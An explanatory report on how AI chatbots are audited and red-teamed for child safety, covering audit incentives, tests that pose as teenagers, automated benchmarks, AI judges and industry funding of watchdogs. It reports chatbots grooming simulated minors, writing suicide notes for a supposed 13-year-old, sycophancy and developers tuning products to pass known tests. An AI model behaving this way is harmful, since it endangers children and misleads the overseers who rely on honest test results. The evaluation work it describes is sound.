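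Concern for their reputations is not always enough to keep auditors honest when their clients pay them. A good reputation helps an auditor only if clients want an accurate report or somebody eventually exposes the inaccurate ones. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more in Gujarat, but false reports were common there anyway. Reputation should work best when there are only a few large firms, each with a valuable name to lose. Yet American credit-rating agencies, which were few and famous, still gave biased ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

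Publishing an audit's findings matters less when a regulator is ready to act on them. The reformed audits in Gujarat went to the plant and the regulator, and pollution fell without any campaign to shame the polluters. A nonprofit without a regulator's support can only apply pressure through publicity, so a company that can stop it from publishing can make its findings useless. In either case, some details should stay private, such as a prompt that reliably gets past a chatbot's safeguards.

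Overseeing the checker need not require an endless series of further checkers. The engineers in Gujarat repeated only a fifth of the readings, and their colleges were not allowed to audit those plants, so they had no customers there to please. By a tentative estimate, the whole reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

### How much an AI auditor needs to see

The conditions give little guidance on how much access is enough. The fullest proposal for AI is *Frontier AI Auditing*, in which Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for outside auditors to verify leading AI companies' claims about safety and security. Some of the group work for organisations that test AI systems and could gain from greater demand for audits, but the proposal would also put tougher rules on those organisations.

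Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. This is the best that current practice achieves, and they recommend it as the minimum for advanced AI in general. At the second level, the auditor sees more private information, takes less on trust and looks at the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues want the companies with the most advanced models to reach this level soon. At the fourth and highest level, the auditor could rule out that the company was deceiving it about anything important. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

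The level of access matters because two honest auditors can justifiably reach very different conclusions if they see different evidence. Suppose one auditor had tested Meta's chatbots in early 2024 through an ordinary teenager's account, and another could read internal policies and interview staff. The first might have come across a romantic conversation and taken it for a malfunction. The second could have learned that staff had objected to such conversations, and Meta would then have found it much harder to explain them as a mistake.

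Companies have legitimate reasons to restrict this kind of access. Outsiders could leak trade secrets or, in child safety assessments, children's private conversations. Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to limit these risks, such as letting a few members of the audit team read sensitive documents on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Currently, companies usually negotiate access case by case, under terms the public rarely sees. They can also influence what an assessment covers and whether it is published.

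Access for a single visit isn't enough either. An AI company can change its model overnight, so an accurate finding may be misleading within days or weeks. An audit in March 2025 could not have caught the sycophantic version of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew the following month. A yearly review like COPPA's would therefore be too slow on its own. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions it depends on and to expire when those conditions change. New releases and serious incidents would trigger fresh reviews, with automatic monitoring in between.

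To keep auditors independent, the proposal would make them disclose their financial ties and impose a waiting period before people move between AI companies and audit firms. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for a friendly auditor. But the proposal only calls for urgent work on alternatives to having the company pay the auditor, so it is weaker on this point than the Gujarat reform. It is stronger on oversight, where Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", like the board that a 2002 law created to oversee the auditors of American public companies. The government would have the final say on its standards, and it could strip a bad auditor of its accreditation.

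The proposal covers harms such as addiction to AI and help with self-harm, but it applies only to general-purpose AI that is no more than a year behind the best available. This gap matters for children because a small companion app running on an older model could fall outside the proposal.

### How one weak step can make an audit useless

An invented example shows why a system can look thorough and still deter nobody. Suppose a company is breaking a child-safety rule, and four things have to happen before it pays a penalty:

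1. An auditor examines the company (probability 0.9).
2. The auditor finds the problem (0.6).
3. The auditor reports it truthfully (0.3).
4. The regulator acts on the report (0.5).

The chance that all four happen is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.081. If the fine is 10, the company can expect to lose 0.81 on average. Being lax earned a company an extra 1 in the two-company game, so a company would still gain by being lax, even though the regulator audits nine companies out of ten.

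Auditing every company would raise the expected penalty only slightly, from 0.81 to 0.9. If the chance of truthful reporting rises from 0.3 to 0.9, the expected penalty triples to 2.43, and the company does better by obeying the rule. Tripling the fine would have the same effect, but legislators may find a larger fine harder to pass, and courts may find it harder to accept.

An improvement of this size is realistic. In Gujarat, the engineers' readings imply that about 44% of readings at the ordinary plants should have been over the limit, but the auditors reported only about 16%. Assuming that auditors seldom made a clean plant look dirty, they were reporting about a third of the violations. Under the new system, the figures were about 39% and 33%, so auditors reported roughly six out of seven violations.

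Multiplying the numbers is correct only if each one is the probability of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. The 0.3, for instance, must be the chance that an auditor who has found this kind of problem will report it. An average over all problems could be misleading. If auditors report minor faults freely but only one in ten serious ones, the chance of a penalty for a serious fault is 0.027, a third of the figure calculated from the average.

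The calculation also counts only penalties that come through the audit. A journalist, a whistleblower or a bereaved family may expose the company first, which makes being lax riskier. The calculation treats the fine as fixed and assumes that the company knows the odds and cares only about its average profit. It also leaves out false accusations, which would punish careful companies along with lax ones.

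The riskiest assumption is that one number can change without affecting the others. A company that can no longer count on a friendly report has more reason to keep the auditor away from the evidence. If restricting access lowers the chance of finding the problem from 0.6 to 0.2, the result is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.081 again. A reform that makes auditors more honest must therefore also protect their access.

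## How well can outsiders test whether an AI product is safe for children?

Anyone can open an account with a chatbot, pretend to be 13 and see how it replies. Nonprofits and academics have run many such tests since 2025 and found alarming replies in nearly every product they tried. It is much harder for them to learn how often real children get such replies, or to show that a product is safe.

### The steps of a test

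Testing whether a chatbot responds properly to a suicidal 14-year-old takes six steps, and the tester's choice at each one can change the result.

1. Define the harm. Describing a suicide method is clearly a failure, but the tester must also decide whether a chatbot fails if it gives a hotline number and then carries on chatting.
2. Stand in for the child. A researcher can play the 14-year-old, or a second AI model can.
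3. Reach the product. The tester can log in to the app as a teenager would, or send messages straight to the underlying model through its API, the interface that software developers use. The API is quicker, but it can bypass the age checks, filters and parental alerts that the company has built around the model.
4. Collect replies. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so one try isn't enough.
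5. Judge the replies. A clinician, a researcher or another AI model decides which ones are harmful.
6. Turn the judgments into a rating. Somebody has to decide how much a few terrible answers should count against thousands of good ones.

Defining the harm may be the hardest step. Bruce Reed, the head of AI at Common Sense Media, said in *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* (Hendrix, 2026) that testing is much easier than setting a standard to test against. A chatbot should usually encourage a troubled child to talk to a parent, but this is bad advice if the parent is hurting her. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) examined 65 answers to children who might be in that position. About a quarter recommended a parent or relative without any caution.

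The Youth AI Safety Institute is already publishing ratings, but Torney writes in *Making AI safety evaluations smarter* that the field's most basic questions about method are still open, including for his own team at the Institute. The Institute has begun working with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. The Institute will concentrate on what to measure, and the Center will help find out which testing methods work and build the missing ones.

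### Researchers using teenage accounts

Researchers at the Institute pose as teenagers who may be curious, vulnerable or provocative, and often repeat the same prompt. Where possible, they set up accounts for a particular age, with the product's protections for minors switched on, according to Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*. The Institute takes money from some of the companies it tests. It shows each company the findings before publication but doesn't let the company edit them.

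The Institute is strictest about five "Red Lines": suicide and self-harm, sexual exploitation, dangerous drugs, delusions, and eating disorders. For instance, it currently expects a product to recognise at least 95% of clear statements that a child is in crisis.

In October 2026 the Institute used this method on ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI had launched in August. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that the Institute tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch and rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. The chatbot refused explicit sexual roleplay. But when testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, the parent accounts received no alert. Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026) reports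 that the product failed on three of the five Red Lines. The chatbot had largely stopped ending its answers with follow-up questions, but it still used other language that encouraged teenagers to keep talking.

OpenAI disputed the findings, saying the tests did not reflect how its safeguards for teenagers work. This objection is weaker than it would be against an API test, because the researchers used the real product with linked accounts. It could still be partly right if, for example, the alerts work better on an account with months of history than on a new one. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing how many alerts it sends and how many crises it misses.

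The final rating depends heavily on the Institute's judgment. It combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood, which is graded in five steps from "unlikely" to "expected". A severe harm makes a product an unacceptable risk even if the harm is only "infrequent", and a high risk if the harm is "unlikely". This sensibly prevents good homework help from cancelling out dangerous answers to a suicidal child. But the published method doesn't give percentages for these grades, so a parent can't tell from the rating how often the product fails.

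### Investigators posing as children

Campaign groups have used similar methods to look for failures rather than produce a full rating. ParentsTogether Action tested Character.AI with the campaign group Heat Initiative for *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025). Adult researchers invented five children aged 12 to 15 and picked 10 characters that might appeal to each child, all with at least 5,000 previous interactions. They talked to each of the 50 characters for 15 minutes, dropped those that gave only perfunctory replies, and talked to the remaining 26 for another 30 to 60 minutes.

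The researchers counted 669 harmful replies in about 50 hours, or one every four and a half minutes. They classified 296 as grooming or sexual exploitation and 173 as emotional manipulation. One character told a 13-year-old how to hide from her parents that she had stopped taking her antidepressants.

These figures don't show what a typical child would have experienced. The researchers sometimes raised sensitive topics, and they spent most of their time with the more talkative characters. They also counted every harmful reply separately, so one long romantic conversation could add dozens to the total. But the test is strong evidence that harmful replies were easy to find. ParentsTogether Action published the full transcripts so that others could check them.

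Character.AI had announced safety features for teenagers nine months earlier, and the test showed these were not enough. The report was one of several pressures on the company before it announced a ban on under-18s.

The campaign group CCDH tested ChatGPT in two ways for *Fake Friend* (2025). Its researchers opened accounts for three invented 13-year-olds and entered 20 prompts from each, on self-harm, eating disorders or drugs. Of the 60 prompts, 45 led to a harmful answer. The researchers then sent each prompt to the API 20 times and labelled the 1,200 replies by hand, with a second person checking the labels. They judged 638 of the replies (53%) harmful.

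CCDH collected 1,200 replies by repeating 60 prompts 20 times each, which makes the test look larger than it was. At least one reply was harmful for 36 of the prompts, and the other 24 produced no harmful replies. Of the 720 replies to those 36 prompts, 638 (89%) were harmful. Whether a reply was harmful therefore depended mostly on the prompt, so repeating each one added little information. If the 1,200 replies had been independent, the margin of error on the overall harmful rate of 53% would be about 3 percentage points. Treating the test as a sample of 60 prompts raises it to about 13.

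CCDH also chose the prompts to look for harmful responses, so the 53% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT harmed teenagers. Some of the questions have harmless answers, such as whether skin-picking delays healing. An API request doesn't include the user's birthday, and few of the prompts mentioned an age, so this half of the test mostly measured how the model answered an anonymous user. The conversations on the teenage accounts are better evidence about children. In one of them, ChatGPT wrote suicide notes for a supposed 13-year-old girl.

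OpenAI replied that it trains ChatGPT to encourage people who mention self-harm to contact a professional or someone they trust, according to PBS. In a follow-up that October, CCDH judged 63 of 120 replies from the newer GPT-5 harmful, compared with 52 of 120 from GPT-4o. OpenAI objected that CCDH had used the API instead of ChatGPT and that the test missed improvements from early October, Futurism reported. The result also doesn't establish that GPT-5 was worse, because even if all the replies were independent, two equally safe models would produce a gap at least this large roughly one time in seven.

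### Automated benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts or scenarios that researchers can run on many models and rerun when a model changes. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and Afroogh, 2025), an early benchmark for child safety, uses 200 hostile prompts from collections that other researchers had made with adults in mind. Newer benchmarks use material about children and sometimes simulate whole conversations.

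The most thorough outside test is probably *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17, and the researchers expanded these into 983 versions. An AI model played the teenager in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots, each lasting up to 20 exchanges. Another AI model judged the chatbots' replies against 22 safety criteria.

The chatbots failed 43.3% of the criteria that applied to them. Adding an instruction that identified the user as a teenager and told the chatbots to put safety first lowered the rate to 24.9%. A chatbot counted as failing a criterion if it failed in any version of a scenario, so the chance of failure in a single conversation was lower than these figures. The instruction cut failures on emotional dependence from 54% to 15%, but the chatbots still mishandled indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of cases.

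The conversations also revealed problems that a single question would miss. Without the added instruction, the failure rate for drug misuse or diagnosing mental illness rose by about 12 percentage points when the teenager pushed back against a limit the chatbot had set. The conversations were identical up to that point, so Mock and colleagues could be fairly confident that the pushback caused the increase.

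*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau et al., 2026) also tested requests from people who want to harm children, such as someone asking how to imitate a child's voice. Seven models were given 500 prompts, and the share of unacceptable replies ranged from 2.3% (Claude Fable 5) to 58.0% (GPT-5.4). The prompts exclude requests for CSAM. Every prompt is one that a model should decline or redirect, so a program that answered everything with "Sorry, I cannot help with that request" would pass 99.9% of the time, although it would be useless to a child in distress.

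Arif and colleagues tested 13 models on the kinds of questions that children aged 7 to 11 ask. When nothing indicated that the user was a child, the models' average scores ranged from 2.74 to 3.31 on a five-point scale. All of them scored above 3.8 when the instructions gave the child's age.

KORA, a child-safety testing project, runs automated tests on both AI models and finished apps. In KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*, an AI model posing as a child talked to 11 apps through their ordinary interfaces, and an AI judge failed 47% of the 1,144 conversations. Seven of the apps coached a simulated child on getting closer to a man in his twenties. Meta AI gave a simulated teenager with anorexia the number of a hotline that had been disconnected since 2023.

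Some developers have made changes because of such results. KORA reports that Pebble, an app maker, switched to a different company's model after seeing its KORA scores, then revised its instructions and ran the test again. But a developer can also tune a product to pass a known test without making it safer in other situations, so Krishna-Kumar and colleagues have kept some prompts private for future tests.

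### Simulated children and changing products

A real teenager may give up after one refusal or keep asking for weeks. Researchers don't know which behaviour their simulated children should copy, so a test could make a product look safer or more dangerous than it is. Four clinicians assessed the realism of the simulated teenagers considered for SAFE-Teen. They rated the chosen one "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other 5, but no teenagers checked its messages. A test of 20 exchanges also can't show whether a child would become dependent on a chatbot over six months, however realistic the simulation is.

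Outsiders testing a model through its API also don't know exactly what instructions and filters the finished product adds. In SAFE-Teen, one added instruction cut failures by more than two-fifths, so leaving out a company's safeguards could seriously distort a result. Testing the app itself can miss safeguards too. KORA used each app's default settings and set up a child's profile only if the app required one, so its scores may not reflect protections that apply only to users identified as minors.

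The Institute's assessments can take weeks, and Torney accepts that a product may have changed by the time the results appear. The Family Online Safety Institute, a nonprofit, found weaknesses in OpenAI's parental controls in November 2025. As TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* notes, that test could not show how ChatGPT for Teens, launched nine months later, would perform. Automated tests can keep up better with product changes, but they also rely the most on simulated children and AI judges.

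### How far to trust the judge

Even experts often disagree about what a chatbot should have written, so an AI judge can at best match an uncertain standard. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians whom OpenAI asked to assess replies about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

Simple agreement can also be misleading. If 99% of replies are harmless, a judge that approves everything will agree with an expert 99% of the time and catch nothing. Researchers therefore use measures such as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. In CAREBench, kappa was 0.55 between the AI judge and parents and 0.52 between two parents, so the judge agreed with parents about as well as parents agreed with each other.

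That judge combined scores from three models, with 70% of the weight on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Another Claude model came first. GPT-5.4 had 25% of the weight and came last, so the judges didn't simply favour themselves. But an independent check on the top-scoring model's replies would be useful, since a model might miss faults it shares with a closely related model.

In SAFE-Teen, the AI judge agreed with the majority of clinicians in 91% of 612 comparisons. Most of these concerned whether a safety criterion applied, which is easier to judge than whether the chatbot met it. Only 58 comparisons concerned the quality of a reply where the criterion applied. Agreement on those was 0.66 on a scale similar to kappa, which is decent but leaves room for many mistakes.

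When harm is rare, most of the replies that a judge flags as harmful can be harmless, even if the judge seems accurate. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 replies are harmful, and that the judge catches 90% of the harmful replies (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of the harmless ones (its specificity). It would flag 90 harmful replies and 495 harmless ones, so about 85% of its flags would be wrong.

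| | Judge raises an alarm | Judge passes the reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless replies | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are correct, or about 15%. Someone who published the judge's count without checking it would report a harm rate of 5.85%, nearly six times the true rate. Correcting the figure requires knowing the judge's error rates very precisely, because if its specificity were 94.15% instead of 95%, it would raise 585 alarms even if every reply were harmless.

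This problem is much smaller in a test that deliberately provokes failures. If 40% of the replies were harmful, about 92% of the same judge's alarms would be correct. An AI judge may therefore work well on a benchmark but badly on ordinary conversations. Having people review the flagged replies would remove most of the false alarms, but it would not find the 10 harmful replies that the judge missed.

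### Why a clean result doesn't prove safety

Testers need only one genuine transcript to prove that a product can give a dangerous answer, but they can't practically collect enough good transcripts to rule that out.

If a chatbot passes 1,000 independent tests in a row, the tester can rule out a failure rate above roughly 0.3% with 95% confidence, but not a lower one. A chatbot that failed 0.3% of the time would have about a 5% chance (0.997^1,000) of passing all 1,000 tests. It would also fail about 30,000 times in 10 million similar conversations. To rule out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence, the tester would need about 3 million conversations without a failure.

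Most tests include far fewer conversations about each danger. KORA included four per app for each of its 26 risks. By the same calculation, an app that passed all four could still fail about half the time. The calculation also assumes that the conversations are independent and resemble what children write. CCDH's repeated prompts were far from independent, and a thousand questions about homework would not show how an app responds to a suicidal child.

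*Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety*, a test of 13 open models, warns that its scores "do not establish suitability for unsupervised use by adolescents".

Tests are better at comparing two versions of a product than at measuring how safe either one is. An unrealistic teenager or a harsh judge often affects both versions in a similar way, and much of that error cancels out in the comparison. SAFE-Teen's evidence that a simple instruction makes chatbots safer is therefore more convincing than its exact failure rates. A regulator could use such comparisons to check whether an update had made a chatbot less safe, if the test was large enough.

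### What company data would add

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. No outside test could have produced this estimate. If the rate were the same among teenagers, 15,000 of every 10 million teenage users would have such conversations each week. A chatbot that only just met the Institute's 95% threshold could still miss 750 of them.

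OpenAI's data also have limits. The company wrote the definitions, built the detector and decided what to publish. It warns that the conversations it tries to detect are so rare that small changes in measurement can greatly alter its estimates. It also reported that GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of a set of conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it chose those conversations for their difficulty, so the figure is not the success rate in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (July 2026) reported that nearly 9 in 10 teenagers on ChatGPT used it in a single week for learning, information, building skills or productivity. That figure is useful, but it doesn't measure how ChatGPT treats a teenager in crisis.

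An outside auditor would learn more from a random sample of minors' real conversations, with names removed. The auditor would also need the number of alerts sent to parents, estimates of how many children the company mistakes for adults, and a record of when the model or its filters changed. Long conversation histories could show whether some children were using a chatbot increasingly heavily, but only research with the children could show whether this use was harming them.

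The sample would have to include conversations that the company's detector had passed as harmless, since the worst failures may be among them. In the invented example, the judge passed 9,415 replies, of which 10 were harmful. An auditor who read 1,000 of these replies at random would expect to find only about one of the harmful ones.

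## Can a watchdog be trusted if AI companies pay for it?

Testing AI products thoroughly is expensive, and AI companies have the money to pay for it and a strong interest in the results. A nonprofit can take this money and still do honest work, but outsiders can't easily tell whether its work is honest, especially if they don't know about the money.

### How a company can compromise a watchdog

The simplest problem is dependence. Suppose a charity gets 40% of its income from one company. Its managers know that losing the money would mean laying off staff, so they may soften a press release or test another company's product first, even if the company never threatens them.

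A company can also use a group's reputation to gain trust. It may secretly sponsor a group that looks independent, so that people trust the message more than if it came from the company. Or it may give money to a well-known group whose leader then praises its product. The leader may be sincere, but a parent can't know whether the group would have praised the product without the money.

Some ties involve no donation. Testers may need a company's data or early access to a product, and the company could refuse them next time if their report is harsh. A person who sits on the boards of both the company and the watchdog has duties to each. A researcher who hopes to work for an AI company has a reason not to offend it.

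A funder's influence over what gets measured is the hardest kind to notice, because every published result can be true. An AI company could pay for tests of explicit language, which its chatbot handles well, but not for tests of emotional dependence. Meta's research grants show how this might happen. *Inside Meta's Spin Machine on Kids and Social Media*, an investigation by the Tech Transparency Project, a group that scrutinises technology companies, identified three rounds of grants for research on Instagram between 2018 and 2021. The 2021 winners received up to $50,000 each and studied topics such as fitness communities and how to warn people who take selfies on cliff edges.

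These are reasonable things to study, and Meta didn't avoid harder subjects entirely. One earlier winner later co-authored a Facebook-funded study that compared anxiety, depression and loneliness in people who did and didn't use Instagram, and found no significant difference. Still, a company can make the research on its product more reassuring by choosing the questions, even if it doesn't change any of the answers.

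### OpenAI and the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition

In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media agreed to promote a joint California ballot measure on chatbots and children. *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit From* (Zukas, 2026) reports that three OpenAI lawyers formed a political committee to promote the measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, on January 8. OpenAI pledged $10 million to the campaign, according to a Wall Street Journal report that month and a later Gizmodo article, *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily Backed*. At the start of April, The San Francisco Standard reported that OpenAI was the coalition's only funder and that some of its members had joined without knowing this.

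OpenAI disclosed the tie to the state. Its *Statement of Members* (2026), a California campaign form that the company's lawyer Ann O'Leary signed on January 22, lists the committee under a registered name that includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI". But few people who receive an email from a children's coalition will look up its filings.

But the February emails described the ballot measure as "sponsored by Common Sense", according to Zukas, and named OpenAI only in the legally required small print on an attached flyer. The measure had two sponsors, Common Sense Media and OpenAI. The campaign then turned from the ballot to the state legislature, and in March its public affairs firms asked groups to endorse "core policy principles for AI child safety". Those requests didn't mention OpenAI, even in small print, and neither did the coalition's home page or membership page.

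The coalition launched publicly on March 17 with 14 member organisations. Two of them left after learning of OpenAI's role, and a third learned of it only when the Standard called. One nonprofit leader told the newspaper that the emails were "pretty misleading", but did not call them lies. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, found out about OpenAI's role beforehand and declined to join. He said he didn't want OpenAI to "write their own rules" on how it deals with children, according to Wilkins in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding Their Work*.

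In OpenAI's defence, its support for the ballot measure was public knowledge. It had announced the measure jointly with Common Sense Media, and in March a group of advocacy organisations including the Electronic Privacy Information Center openly urged the company to withdraw it (EPIC, 2026). A recruit who followed California politics closely might have guessed who was paying, but could still have missed the connection because the March emails asked for support for general principles, not for the measure. The emails also named some state legislators' offices as collaborators, but those legislators told the Standard they hadn't spoken to the coalition about any bill.

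Most of these details rest on one newspaper's reporting. Zukas, who gives the fullest retelling, writes for a company that sells VPNs, which people can use to get around age checks, so the company has its own reasons to dislike the campaign. But the state filing independently confirms the sponsorship, and the confusion reached other journalists. According to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*, NBC Bay Area reported that OpenAI was "joining forces with" the coalition, as though it were a separate group.

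OpenAI and coalition members responded that they were "fighting for the strongest child AI safety law in the nation", according to The News International's *OpenAI caught funding child AI group without disclosure*. This didn't answer the complaint, which was about who had sent the emails. Tom Lyon, a University of Michigan professor who studies corporate political influence, looked at the coalition's website and called it "astroturfing", which means making a company's campaign look like a popular movement. Two months later, OpenAI wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that advocacy groups should not use astroturfing and should "be honest about whom they represent". The post doesn't mention the coalition, whose emails would not have met that standard.

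Gizmodo and Zukas both suggest a financial motive for the campaign. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also chairs World, which sells biometric age checks, and the ballot measure would have required chatbot companies to estimate their users' ages. But OpenAI already had its own system for estimating ages, and neither article offers evidence that World's prospects influenced the campaign.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, explained the partnership with Common Sense Media more convincingly in KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot Measure*. He said the nonprofit has credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that a company needs trust for its "societal license to be able to operate". The February emails also used that credibility by putting Common Sense Media's name where most readers would look for the sponsor.

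### Meta and the National PTA

Meta's ties to children's groups were less secret but still easy to miss. Meta introduced Instagram Teen Accounts in September 2024, and critics in Congress saw them as an attempt to slow down legislation. The company's announcement quoted praise from Yvonne Johnson, president of the National PTA, an American parent-teacher association with more than 20,000 local branches. Johnson also appeared at the launch. The Tech Transparency Project found that the announcement did not mention that Meta was a "national sponsor" of the PTA.

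The relationship dates back to at least 2010, when Facebook promised the PTA $1 million worth of in-kind help. Neither side answered the Tech Transparency Project's questions about how much Meta has given since. The PTA also held Meta-sponsored community events to promote the teen safeguards, and it kept promoting the safeguards after The Washington Post reported that they had failed to keep content about sex, alcohol and drugs away from teenagers.

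Another group that Meta supports, ConnectSafely, wrote a parents' guide to the company's AI chatbot in 2024. The guide explained that Meta had guidelines on what its AI "can and cannot produce". The Wall Street Journal later exposed this chatbot and others for engaging in sexual role-play with children's accounts. ConnectSafely may have known nothing about this, but a parent who trusted the guide would have been less likely to check.

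Meta has also used such groups' work to argue against regulation. In 2023 its head of safety, Antigone Davis, gave a written declaration supporting a lawsuit against Utah's new social media law. She cited ConnectSafely's guide to Instagram as evidence of Meta's commitment to teenagers. She wrote that Meta "collaborates" with the group but did not mention that Meta also funds it.

The PTA said in its defence that it wants "a seat at the table" wherever people make decisions about children, and that it doesn't endorse any social media platform. A parents' association can influence a company more easily if the two are on speaking terms. But the PTA could have advised Meta without taking its money, and most parents would read Johnson's applause as an endorsement. Meta said that the groups disclose its support on their own websites and that it lists its partnerships on its help pages, but a parent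 who reads only the announcement wouldn't see those disclosures.

PROJECT ROCKIT, an Australian anti-bullying group that Meta funds, has a better argument. Its chief executive, Lucy Thomas, said it signs only agreements with a clause that protects its right to criticise the company. In January 2025 both PROJECT ROCKIT and ConnectSafely publicly raised concerns about Meta's decision to end third-party fact-checking and moderate less content, so the funding didn't always stop them from criticising Meta. Yet when Thomas criticised Australia's ban on social media for under-16s in a television interview, she didn't mention that Meta funds her group. Her view may well have been sincere, and she pointed out that many academics share it, but viewers should have known about the funding.

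In February 2026 the PTA told its members that it would no longer seek funding from Meta, citing "heightened public scrutiny and legal ...", according to Tech Transparency Project's *National PTA Cuts Ties with Meta* (2026). The Tech Transparency Project's investigation, published six months earlier, may have contributed, but hundreds of school districts were also suing Meta and other platforms. The PTA explained its decision in terms of its reputation, without conceding that Meta's money had affected its judgment.

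Google has such partners too. KSL's *Meta and Google fund US kids' groups, as critics warn of social media risk*, a Reuters investigation, found that Google had sponsored Sesame Street and the Girl Scouts and paid the children's magazine Highlights at least $5 million. A Google-sponsored issue of Highlights taught its readers, aged six to 12, to make a "sleeping bag" for their devices at night. Seven parents who campaign for limits on technology told Reuters that this makes it seem normal for such young children to own smartphones. Sesame Workshop said Google had no control over its lessons. Some of the materials sponsored by Google and Meta taught useful skills, such as avoiding scams.

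Google also relies on the Family Online Safety Institute, which reviewed Google's internet-safety curriculum and gets most of its revenue from technology companies, including Google. OpenAI has joined the institute too, but in November 2025 the institute found weaknesses in OpenAI's parental controls. This shows that a group funded mostly by industry can still publish unwelcome findings.

### The Youth AI Safety Institute

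Common Sense Media launched the Youth AI Safety Institute on May 5, 2026, with an annual budget of $20 million. Its industry-related funders are Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest. The institute names them on its website, in Common Sense Media's *We're crash-testing AI*, and acknowledges that some make products it tests. This disclosure is far more open than the coalition's emails or Meta's announcement.

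The list gives no amounts, however. The Institute could manage without the three companies' money if it came to $1 million a year, or 5% of the budget, but if it came to $12 million, losing it would end most of the work. The label "philanthropic" covers the Institute's other funders, but it doesn't show whether they have money in AI. They include the Walton Family Foundation and the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, but also several professional investors and the Bezos Family Foundation, which shares its name with the founder of Amazon.

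The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI, though it sounds like a separate charity. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a web page by critics of the company, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. It therefore makes sense to treat a grant from the Foundation as money from OpenAI when judging conflicts of interest.

The Institute has rules to protect its independence. At the launch, Common Sense Media (2026) promised that the Institute would have complete editorial independence over its published results. It also excluded current employees and affiliates of funders and partner organisations from the board of advisers. Former employees of other technology companies can serve, and one adviser, John Giannandrea, led AI work at Google and Apple. He has knowledge the Institute needs, and neither company is on its list of funders. A similar rule would matter more for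 the staff who test the products than for the advisers.

In his interview with Hendrix, Bruce Reed of Common Sense Media answered critics of the funding by saying that the companies have no say in the tests, the results or what the Institute publishes, and that money also comes from philanthropy. He said his organisation has been rating media for 20 years and "we get yelled at all the time by the companies whose products we rate". This is a good answer to the charge that funders edit the reports, but a weaker one to the worry that staff will think about next year's grant even if nobody mentions it.

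Common Sense Media also lobbies for laws, sometimes alongside companies it rates. When it joined OpenAI in backing a California ballot measure in January, it gave up the right for families to sue that was in its original proposal, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026). Other advocates objected that its chief executive, Jim Steyer, had negotiated with OpenAI alone, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. Compromises like this are normal in politics and don't show that anyone softened a rating. Reed says the Institute will not do advocacy, but it operates under Common Sense Media, so the same organisation bargains with OpenAI and grades its products. A separate legal body with its own board would make the separation between advocacy and ratings more convincing.

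### What the ratings can show about bias

Common Sense Media had rated several chatbots by the time Hendrix interviewed Reed in May. The last row of the table is the Institute's later assessment of ChatGPT for Teens.

| Product | Maker | Does the maker fund the Institute? | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Anthropic | Yes | Moderate risk |
| ChatGPT-5 | OpenAI | Yes, through its Foundation | High risk |
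| Gemini for schools | Google | No | High risk |
| Grok | xAI | No | Unacceptable risk |
| ChatGPT for Teens (October 2026) | OpenAI | Yes, through its Foundation | Unacceptable risk |

In the first four rows, the funders did slightly better than the non-funders. This is very weak evidence of bias. If you shuffled those four ratings at random among the products, Anthropic and OpenAI would do at least this well one time in three.

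The products may also differ in safety. Claude has the best rating in the table and Anthropic is a funder, which should make a reader suspicious. But CAREBench also ranked a Claude model first and an OpenAI model last, although Claude models did most of the judging. The ratings could instead have influenced the funding. Common Sense Media had published assessments of Claude and ChatGPT before it announced the Institute's funders, and a company may be more willing to support a watchdog that has already rated it well.

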